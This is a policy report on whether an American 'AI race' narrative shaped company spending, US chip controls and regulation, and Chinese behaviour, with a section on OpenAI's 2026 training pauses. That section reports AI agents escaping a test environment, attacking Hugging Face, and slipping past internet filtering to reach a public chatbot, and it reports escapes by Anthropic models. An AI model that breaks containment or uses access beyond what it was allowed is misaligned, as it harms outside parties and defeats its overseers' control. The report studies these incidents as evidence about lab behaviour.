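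On Monday 27 January shares in Nvidia fell 17 per cent, which took almost $600 billion off its value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. If they had expected a closer Chinese rival to make American companies spend more, they would have had a reason to buy Nvidia shares.

The companies kept or raised their spending plans. Zuckerberg had announced on 24 January, after R1's release but before the crash, that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. He defended the plan the following week, and Meta spent about $72 billion. Alphabet said on 4 February that it would spend $75 billion, and it spent about $91 billion. Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend $80 billion in its financial year, although TD Cowen analysts reported in February that it had cancelled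 some data centre leases.

Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. This explanation had nothing to do with China. If the cost of running a model halves and people use it three times as much, total spending on computing rises by half. Cloud revenue has grown strongly since then, which is consistent with his explanation.

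Altman responded more like someone in a race. He called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already promised that model within weeks, so the release may have moved by only a few days. Still, Altman was openly saying that a rival had made him go faster. He was reacting to a working product, though, and would have had a commercial reason to do so even if DeepSeek had been in California.

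The episode therefore doesn't clearly show which explanation is right. R1 made a Chinese rival look closer, which would encourage a company that believed it was in a race to spend more. It also made a lead look harder to keep, which should have discouraged anyone spending to win permanently. Companies hardly cut their spending. Either they expected enough demand to make the data centres profitable, or they were so worried about falling behind that they kept spending despite evidence that a lead might not last.

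R1 was a real achievement, unlike the missile gap. In Washington, it mostly strengthened opinions that people already held. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Howard Lutnick, whom Trump had nominated as commerce secretary, told senators that export controls needed stronger backing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that R1 was roughly in line with the steady fall in the cost of AI, and that it made export controls more important.

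### Apple stays out

Apple's results are evidence against the claim that companies must spend heavily on AI or fail. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) reports that Apple's capital spending fell from $12.7 billion to $9 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026, less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Alphabet spent more than five times that much in a single quarter. Apple's free cash flow rose by 38 per cent to a record $136 billion, about twice that of the four big spenders combined.

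Investors seemed content with Apple, whose shares had gained about 25 per cent in 2026 by 2 November. The four others ranged from a loss of about 11 per cent to a gain of about 6 per cent (Prior, 2026, *Apple's (NASDAQ: AAPL) $9 Billion Capex Bet*). When Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, its shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day. Chittum attributes the fall partly to heavy spending but also to disappointing earnings and slower growth in Google's search business. These prices make it hard to argue that shareholders are forcing companies to race.

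Apple is investing in AI. Its research spending, which includes work on chips and models, rose by 32 per cent to $45.8 billion. Its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said the company would "significantly increase" its investment in AI. When asked whether Apple would spend more on equipment, John Ternus said it was spending what it needed for its plans.

Apple sells devices and can pay other companies for AI it does not build, so its restraint depends partly on their spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and a cloud company that stopped building would soon have no more capacity to sell. Apple's example shows that a very large technology company can stay out of the build-out and prosper, at least for now, but it doesn't show that a frontier lab could do the same.

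### OpenAI stops twice

A common argument against slowing down is that a lab that paused would lose to one that didn't. OpenAI partly tested this in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

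On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. In an incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted it had assumed in its safety case that this could not happen. The company stopped that training run, and on 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Work resumed on 1 October.

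OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. After the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic may have slowed down. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training in response to escapes by its own models. No other outlet seems to have reported these details.

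So a leading lab can stop some of its most important work without waiting for its competitors, even in an unfavourable political climate. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in the week of the September announcement, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

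The pauses are weaker evidence that a lab would stop for long, or would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. OpenAI was repairing failures in its own controls, and another escape could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. In terms of the game described earlier, the incidents had raised c, the danger a player runs by racing, so even a company that badly wanted to win had a reason to hold back.

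OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The two-week pause and the wider one announced on 25 September lasted a total of about 20 days. Losing all progress for that long would use up more than a fifth of a three-month lead and put a lab with a two-week lead behind its nearest rival. The real loss was probably smaller, because some work continued in August and ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running throughout. Monitoring may be the more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and a rival that monitored less would save some of that money.

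## What the story did to American policy

Governments can speed up or slow down a whole industry by changing what companies may sell or what they must test before release. American officials and lobbyists have used the race story to argue about many such rules. The story changed a decision only if officials would otherwise have chosen differently, so judging its effect requires looking at their other reasons and at the times when the argument failed.

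### The chip controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In its announcement, the Commerce Department cited weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses. According to a history of Biden's China strategy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, officials also acted because they thought that countries that mastered AI first would gain disproportionately, and that limiting China's technology was essential to winning a race to AGI.

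The technology staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. For example, if one country's computing power triples every year and its rival's only doubles, after five years the rival has about an eighth as much.

The staff also wanted "as large of a lead as possible", whereas their predecessors had been content to keep China about two generations of chips behind. The technical reason was that China could combine many older chips to match a few new ones. Tarun Chhabra, who ran the technology staff, gave another reason in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the two-generation rule became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America had no great rival preparing to fight it. A belief about China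 thus changed what officials were trying to achieve, which is good evidence for the second of the four links, from belief to conduct.

Officials had reasons for the controls that did not depend on AGI, so some controls would probably have come even if nobody in government had been thinking about it. The Pentagon worried that the Chinese army was catching up. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI would drive future military operations and that America never put its forces "into a fair fight". He also saw the policy as continuing that of the first Trump administration, which had worked to stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

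The Treasury Department accepted that China was a rival but drew a different conclusion. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and thought America would have more leverage if Chinese companies still depended on American technology. Nvidia and other chipmakers also lobbied hard against the controls. The staff had a plan ready by late 2021, but the argument delayed it for most of a year. A dispute unrelated to AI helped determine the timing. The Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with military exercises and missile launches. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

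Much of this evidence comes from recollections made after ChatGPT had made AGI a common topic in Washington, so people may remember thinking about AGI more than they did. Transformer dates the administration's strongest concern with AGI to after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. Chhabra recalled that language models were already a big focus in 2022, but that the controls were easier to explain by pointing to chips used for nuclear modelling and weapons design. He conceded that such work was too small in scale for the controls to really affect it. If he is right, the public reasons understated how much officials cared about AI.

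### California's safety bill and the ban on state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most expensive models for severe dangers before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had a local economic reason to listen to the industry.

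Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his public letter. But a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. DeepSeek had by then made Chinese competition look more serious, so if fear of China had decided the first bill, it should have counted at least as much against the second. The content of the bills and the companies' objections to them probably mattered more.

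Opponents of state regulation then tried to stop it nationally. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, collects the arguments made for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Supporters also argued that companies would struggle to comply with fifty sets of rules.

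The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians, and many Republican governors objected to losing their powers. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other supporters gave up after a compromise collapsed. Still, the race argument had not kept a majority behind the moratorium, even though leaders of both parties accepted that there was a race. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, voted to remove the moratorium despite having warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

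President Trump returned to the idea that December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order again described a race with America's adversaries. An executive order cannot cancel state laws as an act of Congress could, so the Senate defeat still mattered.

### "Winning the Race"

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan's first sentence says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and wider use of AI by the government, especially the military. It also proposes deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal guidelines on AI risk.

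Wanting to beat China might well explain the plan's faster approval of data centres, but it hardly explains the proposal to delete the word "diversity" from a set of guidelines, which matched the administration's wider campaign against diversity programmes. Much of the plan's deregulation also had an earlier source in the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. That order required companies to report on safety. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks later justified the decision after the fact by saying that R1 had shown it to be right.

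The plan still included some safety measures. It recommended research on making AI more reliable and easier to control, and government testing of advanced models for dangers to national security.

The Pentagon provides a clearer sign that belief in a race changed how much risk officials would accept. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems and told it that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its users and makers intend. Hegseth was telling his department to take more risk because of how fast it expected others to move, which is what this report means by a race. The order doesn't show how much testing the armed forces gave up.

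### The order Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that the company limited its release. The White House drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily let security agencies examine such models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. The draft stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

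Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also gave the lead over China as his reason.

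Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly argued that the voluntary reviews could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Both were developing advanced models, so they had a commercial interest in avoiding delays. Agencies had also been fighting over which would do the testing, and one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Any one of these could have made him hesitate.

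Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the draft, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The race argument therefore delayed the order briefly and may have shortened the review, though companies would have wanted a shorter review even without a Chinese rival.

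Even a 90-day review would not have set American developers back 90 days. A company could have declined to take part, and one that agreed could have kept working on its next model while officials examined the last one. The delay would mainly have hurt sales and the partners waiting for access.

Trump was also under pressure to regulate AI. Shortly before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to require testing of powerful models. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. This pressure may help explain why the race argument only delayed the order.

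### Restricting chips and selling them

The Biden administration used the race story to justify restricting chip sales, and the second Trump administration used it to justify expanding them. In March 2025, when Trump's officials asked for advice on their AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The administration then blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed the decision that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person.

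Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software on which AI runs. In December 2025 Trump announced he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

Lutnick's argument for keeping China dependent was close to the one the Treasury had made under Biden. Both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China, but Biden rejected the argument and Trump accepted it. Their shared belief in a race therefore cannot explain why they chose differently.

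The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by winning. Cutting off China's chips makes most sense to people who expect AGI soon. If AI will instead spread slowly through the economy, selling chips brings in revenue and may keep foreign customers from switching to Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that critics' fears about selling the H200 depend on superintelligence being near. It based this on the claim that AI progress had reached a plateau, which has not held up well. The two sides also had different interests, so a president who listened to Nvidia would hear more about lost sales than one who listened to national security staff.

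Belief in a race did not determine domestic regulation either. Biden's officials required companies to report on safety while trying to stop China from catching up, and Trump's officials dropped the requirement in order to compete with China. The story may still have influenced both administrations' desire to build data centres faster. Biden signed an order offering federal land for them in his last week in office. But demand for computing power also gave both presidents an economic reason to build them.

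The race story therefore seems to work more as a test for proposals than as an instruction to adopt a particular policy. Supporters of a policy must explain how it keeps America ahead, and people with opposite aims have done so. Proposals that openly give up some of the lead, or share it with China, have much more trouble winning support.

### Is the lead worth the safeguards?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He leaves aside whether there is a race and asks whether giving up oversight would make a country more secure. He argues that it could do so only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, regulation substantially slows innovation, and a lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer.

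Abiri rejects all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently weaken its safeguards for an advantage that lasts less than a year. He says clear rules can help companies by making it less uncertain what the law will require. He also expects deregulation to give more people tools for propaganda, hacking and eventually biological weapons, and later to lead countries to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

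His second point is the weakest, because much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. A carmaker can measure its emissions, but there is no agreed way yet to show that an advanced model is safe, so AI rules could cause longer and less predictable delays. The shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion, since a country with a narrow lead has less time for safety tests than one with a wide lead.

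How much a delay shrinks a lead depends on how the follower makes progress. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a safety rule delays each of their releases by a month. If Chinese companies advance by copying those releases, the rule delays them by a month as well and the lead stays at six months. If they make the same discoveries independently, the lead falls to five months.

Arbel and Tokson think copying matters a great deal. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release still showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. If this is typical, American companies that hurry are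 partly helping their rivals speed up. But governments could also respond by guarding models more closely, which would protect the American lead without slowing anyone down.

Arbel and Tokson also say that AI has no finish line and that a race to one may be a "hyperstition", roughly a self-fulfilling prophecy. They concede that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and hard-won experience. AI that could improve itself might also give its owner a lasting lead, but they doubt it because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Their disagreement with supporters of a race is largely about this possibility. If Arbel and Tokson are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter enormously.

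Former officials reply that the rival is real, whatever metaphor fits best. Chhabra argues that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view, so the army can use any commercial AI these companies build. He also says that China is planning military operations against the United States. He thinks critics of the chip controls, who often point out that Chinese AI has kept improving, should ask how much better it would be with unlimited chips. On this view, an official who waited for proof that China was racing would be risking soldiers' lives.

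This is a strong argument for denying China military technology, and it doesn't depend on AGI. Chhabra has a stake in the question, since he helped create the controls and now works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, but the danger could still be real. Anyone making the argument also has to account for the risk that American precautions will alarm China, which an official concerned only with being unprepared might overlook.

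Competition with China is a weaker argument for dropping safety tests. Anthropic has warned about China as loudly as any American lab, yet it supported the order that Trump postponed. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, but think it is justified because advanced models could help criminals and hostile governments break into American systems. Concern about China is therefore compatible with regulating AI, and may even be a reason to do it.

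### Trump's autumn

Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest how hard it is for people who tell the race story to depart from it. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)). By the 14th he was describing a conspiracy against AI.

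On 26 September, after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and rejected working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet three days later he announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

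Throughout these weeks Trump insisted that America had to stay ahead, but he kept changing his mind about what this allowed. Some of the changes are smaller than they sound, because a voluntary accord does little to slow AI development. Others may reflect the congressional elections in early November, since voters in both parties were worried about data centres. Either way, he accepted some safeguards even though he believed that "whoever wins AI wins".

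Trump's reasoning about the lead is also odd. American officials hurried to build missiles because they thought they were behind, but Trump refused to slow down because America was ahead "by a lot". A large lead would normally leave more time for safety tests. If being behind and being far ahead are both reasons to hurry, nothing we learned about China's progress could justify slowing down, and the belief that China is close cannot be driving the policy. But someone who expects the winner to dominate for good might still want to widen even a large lead.

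Trump was more consistent in refusing to cooperate with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that, despite progress at the summit, he was still refusing to work with Beijing even as he reached a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. The story seems to have left him fairly free to bargain with companies at home but much less willing to bargain with China.

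## Whether China is racing, and whether American talk made it race

If American talk has created a race with China, China must be hurrying because of how fast it expects America to go, and it must have started because of what Americans said or did. There is plenty of evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but much less about what its leaders would do if they thought America was going slowly.

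### What Beijing has planned

The central government's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. Its purpose is to spread AI through factories, laboratories, public services and government offices. The council set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no target for AGI.

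The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, are similar. The party's call to "seize the commanding heights" of AI sounds like a race, but it refers to industrial applications. The party also calls for better AI laws and ethical rules. Its most urgent language concerns technologies including chips, machine tools and basic software, for which it wants "extraordinary measures". The recommendations show more sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project in chipmaking than in AGI.

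In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen senior leaders, told officials to treat developing AGI as important and to guard against its risks, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. At a Politburo study session two years later, Xi Jinping called for a national effort to become self-reliant in AI, including its chips and software, and for a focus on applications.

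Rendall and colleagues argue that China's behaviour lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models and usually publish detailed technical papers with each major release. A government racing for permanent dominance would have good reason to stop this. But openness also has commercial uses. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, says Alibaba released its models to win cloud customers and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. There are also some signs of secrecy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

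### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet spent almost three times that yearly amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alibaba later said it would spend more than it had promised, and local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, so the Chinese effort is somewhat larger than the spending totals suggest, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

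Low spending could mean that China is not racing, or that it is racing with less money and fewer chips. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so China may be trying as hard as anyone despite spending less. Beijing's actions when it has a choice are more informative than its spending.

Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than any China makes in quantity. Graylin reports that the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it, and that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

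As an invented example, suppose foreign chips would give Chinese labs 10 units of computing power a year. Chinese chips would give them 4 units in the first year and 50% more each year after that, provided that Chinese chipmakers had the market to themselves. After three years, the labs would have had a total of 30 units from foreign chips or 19 from Chinese ones. After six years, the totals would be 60 and 83. A government that expected the contest to end within three years would buy the foreign chips. One that expected to compete for decades, or feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, would protect its own chipmakers.

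Beijing's preference for Chinese chips has apparently slowed at least one leading lab. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the failed attempt had delayed the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is racing to AGI. The H200 evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which made refusing to import them less of a setback.

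There is no public sign that Beijing has gathered the country's best chips and researchers into a single project. Graylin describes companies that compete far more than they coordinate, and claims that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025.

### The case that China is racing

Some heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as the company's goal since 2023. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a first step towards superintelligence. Wu was speaking at a conference for cloud customers and had computing power to sell, but people in Washington take talk of AGI seriously from several Americans who also have computing power to sell.

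The Chinese state helps pay for the AI industry and can direct its companies. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), on top of the much larger chip fund of 2024. Graylin, who is sceptical of the race story, concedes that the state can steer companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. His example is its recent push for labs to adapt models to Chinese chips before release.

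Chinese models are also close behind the best American ones. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months. That estimate compares publicly available models, so it leaves out any stronger ones that American labs haven't released. Rapley thinks China is catching up but doesn't yet seem close to AI that can speed up its own development (*America and China are stuck in different AI races*, 2026).

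American officials say that much of this progress is copied through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Next Web reports that in September three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

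Graylin replies that nearly all labs distil one another's models, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. The second point doesn't refute the charge, since a country with excellent researchers can also copy. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered copying the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

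Distillation is odd evidence for a race to be first, because it is a cheap way to keep up but a company that learns mainly from the answers of another company's model will find it hard to overtake. The more of China's progress the accusers attribute to copying, the less they can use the narrow gap as evidence of an independent Chinese drive towards AGI. The gap would still show that Chinese companies are determined not to fall behind.

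The strongest argument that China is racing is that, if AGI emerges from ordinary commercial development, China is a serious contender whatever its government plans, because it has ambitious labs a few months behind the leader and a state able to take control of them. A secret programme is also possible. The strongest argument that China isn't racing is that Beijing has repeatedly put independence from American suppliers ahead of speed. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to do that.

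The second argument seems to better describe what the Chinese state is doing now. Some Chinese companies are probably racing one another and American labs. The state is competing hard, but it is pushing for its own chips mainly because America might refuse to sell to it, rather than because of how fast America is developing AI.

Graylin compares the two countries to hunters. America is after a stag, superintelligence, while China catches hares, the practical uses of AI in industry and medicine. The comparison comes from the stag hunt, or assurance game, in which nobody can catch the stag alone. It fits badly in that respect, because American labs expect to build superintelligence without Chinese help. But it suggests why China might not speed up just because America has. If China is content with the practical uses of AI, it has no reason to pursue superintelligence unless it fears what America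 would do with it.

Instead of faster research, that fear might lead to something far worse than a race. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan, where the best chips are made, that it would not otherwise have considered.

### How China responded to the controls

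China's clearest responses have been to restrictions on what it can buy. The United States extended its chip controls on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which it had already limited, and of antimony, which has military uses. The Cairo Review essay also counts later limits on rare earths as retaliation for the chip controls. But China imposed those limits two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, so they probably had more to do with the trade war.

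China's push to make its own chips began before the 2022 export controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. It became more anxious after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, when few people in either government were thinking about AGI. The 2022 controls then gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to want domestic chips too, because a lab that can't count on Nvidia needs another supplier.

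Triolo calls the arms race to AGI "what now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy" and mentions DeepSeek's rise and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the chip industry. Neither is a good example of such a prophecy. Huawei was reacting to restrictions that began in 2019, and the hedge fund that created DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the 2022 export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Triolo also suggests that officials in Beijing know the American story about decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. If so, the story is very unlikely to have motivated them.

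American talk of an AI race could still have affected China even if no one in Beijing believed it. In Merton's example, depositors ruined the bank by withdrawing their money, whether or not the bankers had heard the rumour. If a belief in a race to AGI helped produce the chip controls, as some of the officials involved recall, and the controls made China hurry to replace American chips, then the belief changed China's conduct. But Washington also had military reasons for the controls, so China might have faced some of them anyway. And the effort to replace American chips made China's chip industry more self-sufficient, which makes China a stronger rival in the long run but doesn't make it a competitor for AGI now.

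Controls can also slow a rival while giving it more reason to hurry. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Asia Times (2026) had found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. The two predictions could both be right if they apply to different periods.

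### How China responded to words

Chinese decisions that followed American talk alone are harder to find. Beijing published the details of AI+ a month after the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opened by declaring a race, but officials must have written most of them before that plan appeared. China's premier had announced AI+ in March 2024, and the State Council approved the detailed version eight days after the American plan came out.

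The Chinese participant whom Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai thought that the plan's first line had made things harder for people arguing for safety. Chinese safety policy does not seem to have weakened afterwards, which suggests that the damage was not severe. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a new safety framework that dealt with the danger of losing control of AI, and in October the legislature added AI risks to the Cybersecurity Law. Both had been in preparation for some time, and the advocates might have won more without the plan, but they had not lost the argument.

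The best example of China reacting to American words is one in which the reaction seems to have held back its own labs. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's boast about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had insulted some Chinese leaders, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Washington had just made chips easier to get, so a new restriction cannot explain the response. Beijing had other reasons, including a suspicion that the chips contained back doors, and it already wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. But if the report is right, the boast helped change Chinese policy, and the immediate effect was to leave Chinese labs with less computing power.

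Beijing has usually responded to American statements with statements of its own. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one's interest. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also quotes Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xin thinks fear of rivals catching up is pushing safety aside in Washington, and warns against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages".

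This objection matters for anyone who wants both countries to slow down. Amodei had proposed that democracies slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. A Chinese official could reasonably hear this as a proposal to freeze the contest while America is ahead, and would have little reason to join in, even if it might sound like restraint to an American. According to Rapley, Beijing's attitude is that Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to stop, but China has no intention of stopping for them. He adds that in many respects the Chinese government takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does.

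American offers to talk can be misread too. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks in the summer of 2026 to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. People who interpret an offer this way may conclude that pressure is working. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue but complained that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

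In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the fullest Chinese account of how the idea of an AI race could reinforce itself. Xiao argues that when each side thinks the other's gain is its own loss, officials come to see even precautions as hostile and cooperation as a concession. This is plausible, and close to what Jervis wrote about the spiral model. But Xiao names no Chinese decision that this idea changed. The state media and scholars quoted here also have reasons to blame American rhetoric, and what they publish is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders say to one another.

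### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they announced new channels for consultation, which Fudan University (2026) welcomed as a move towards a more pragmatic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed more doubt about what the channels would achieve.

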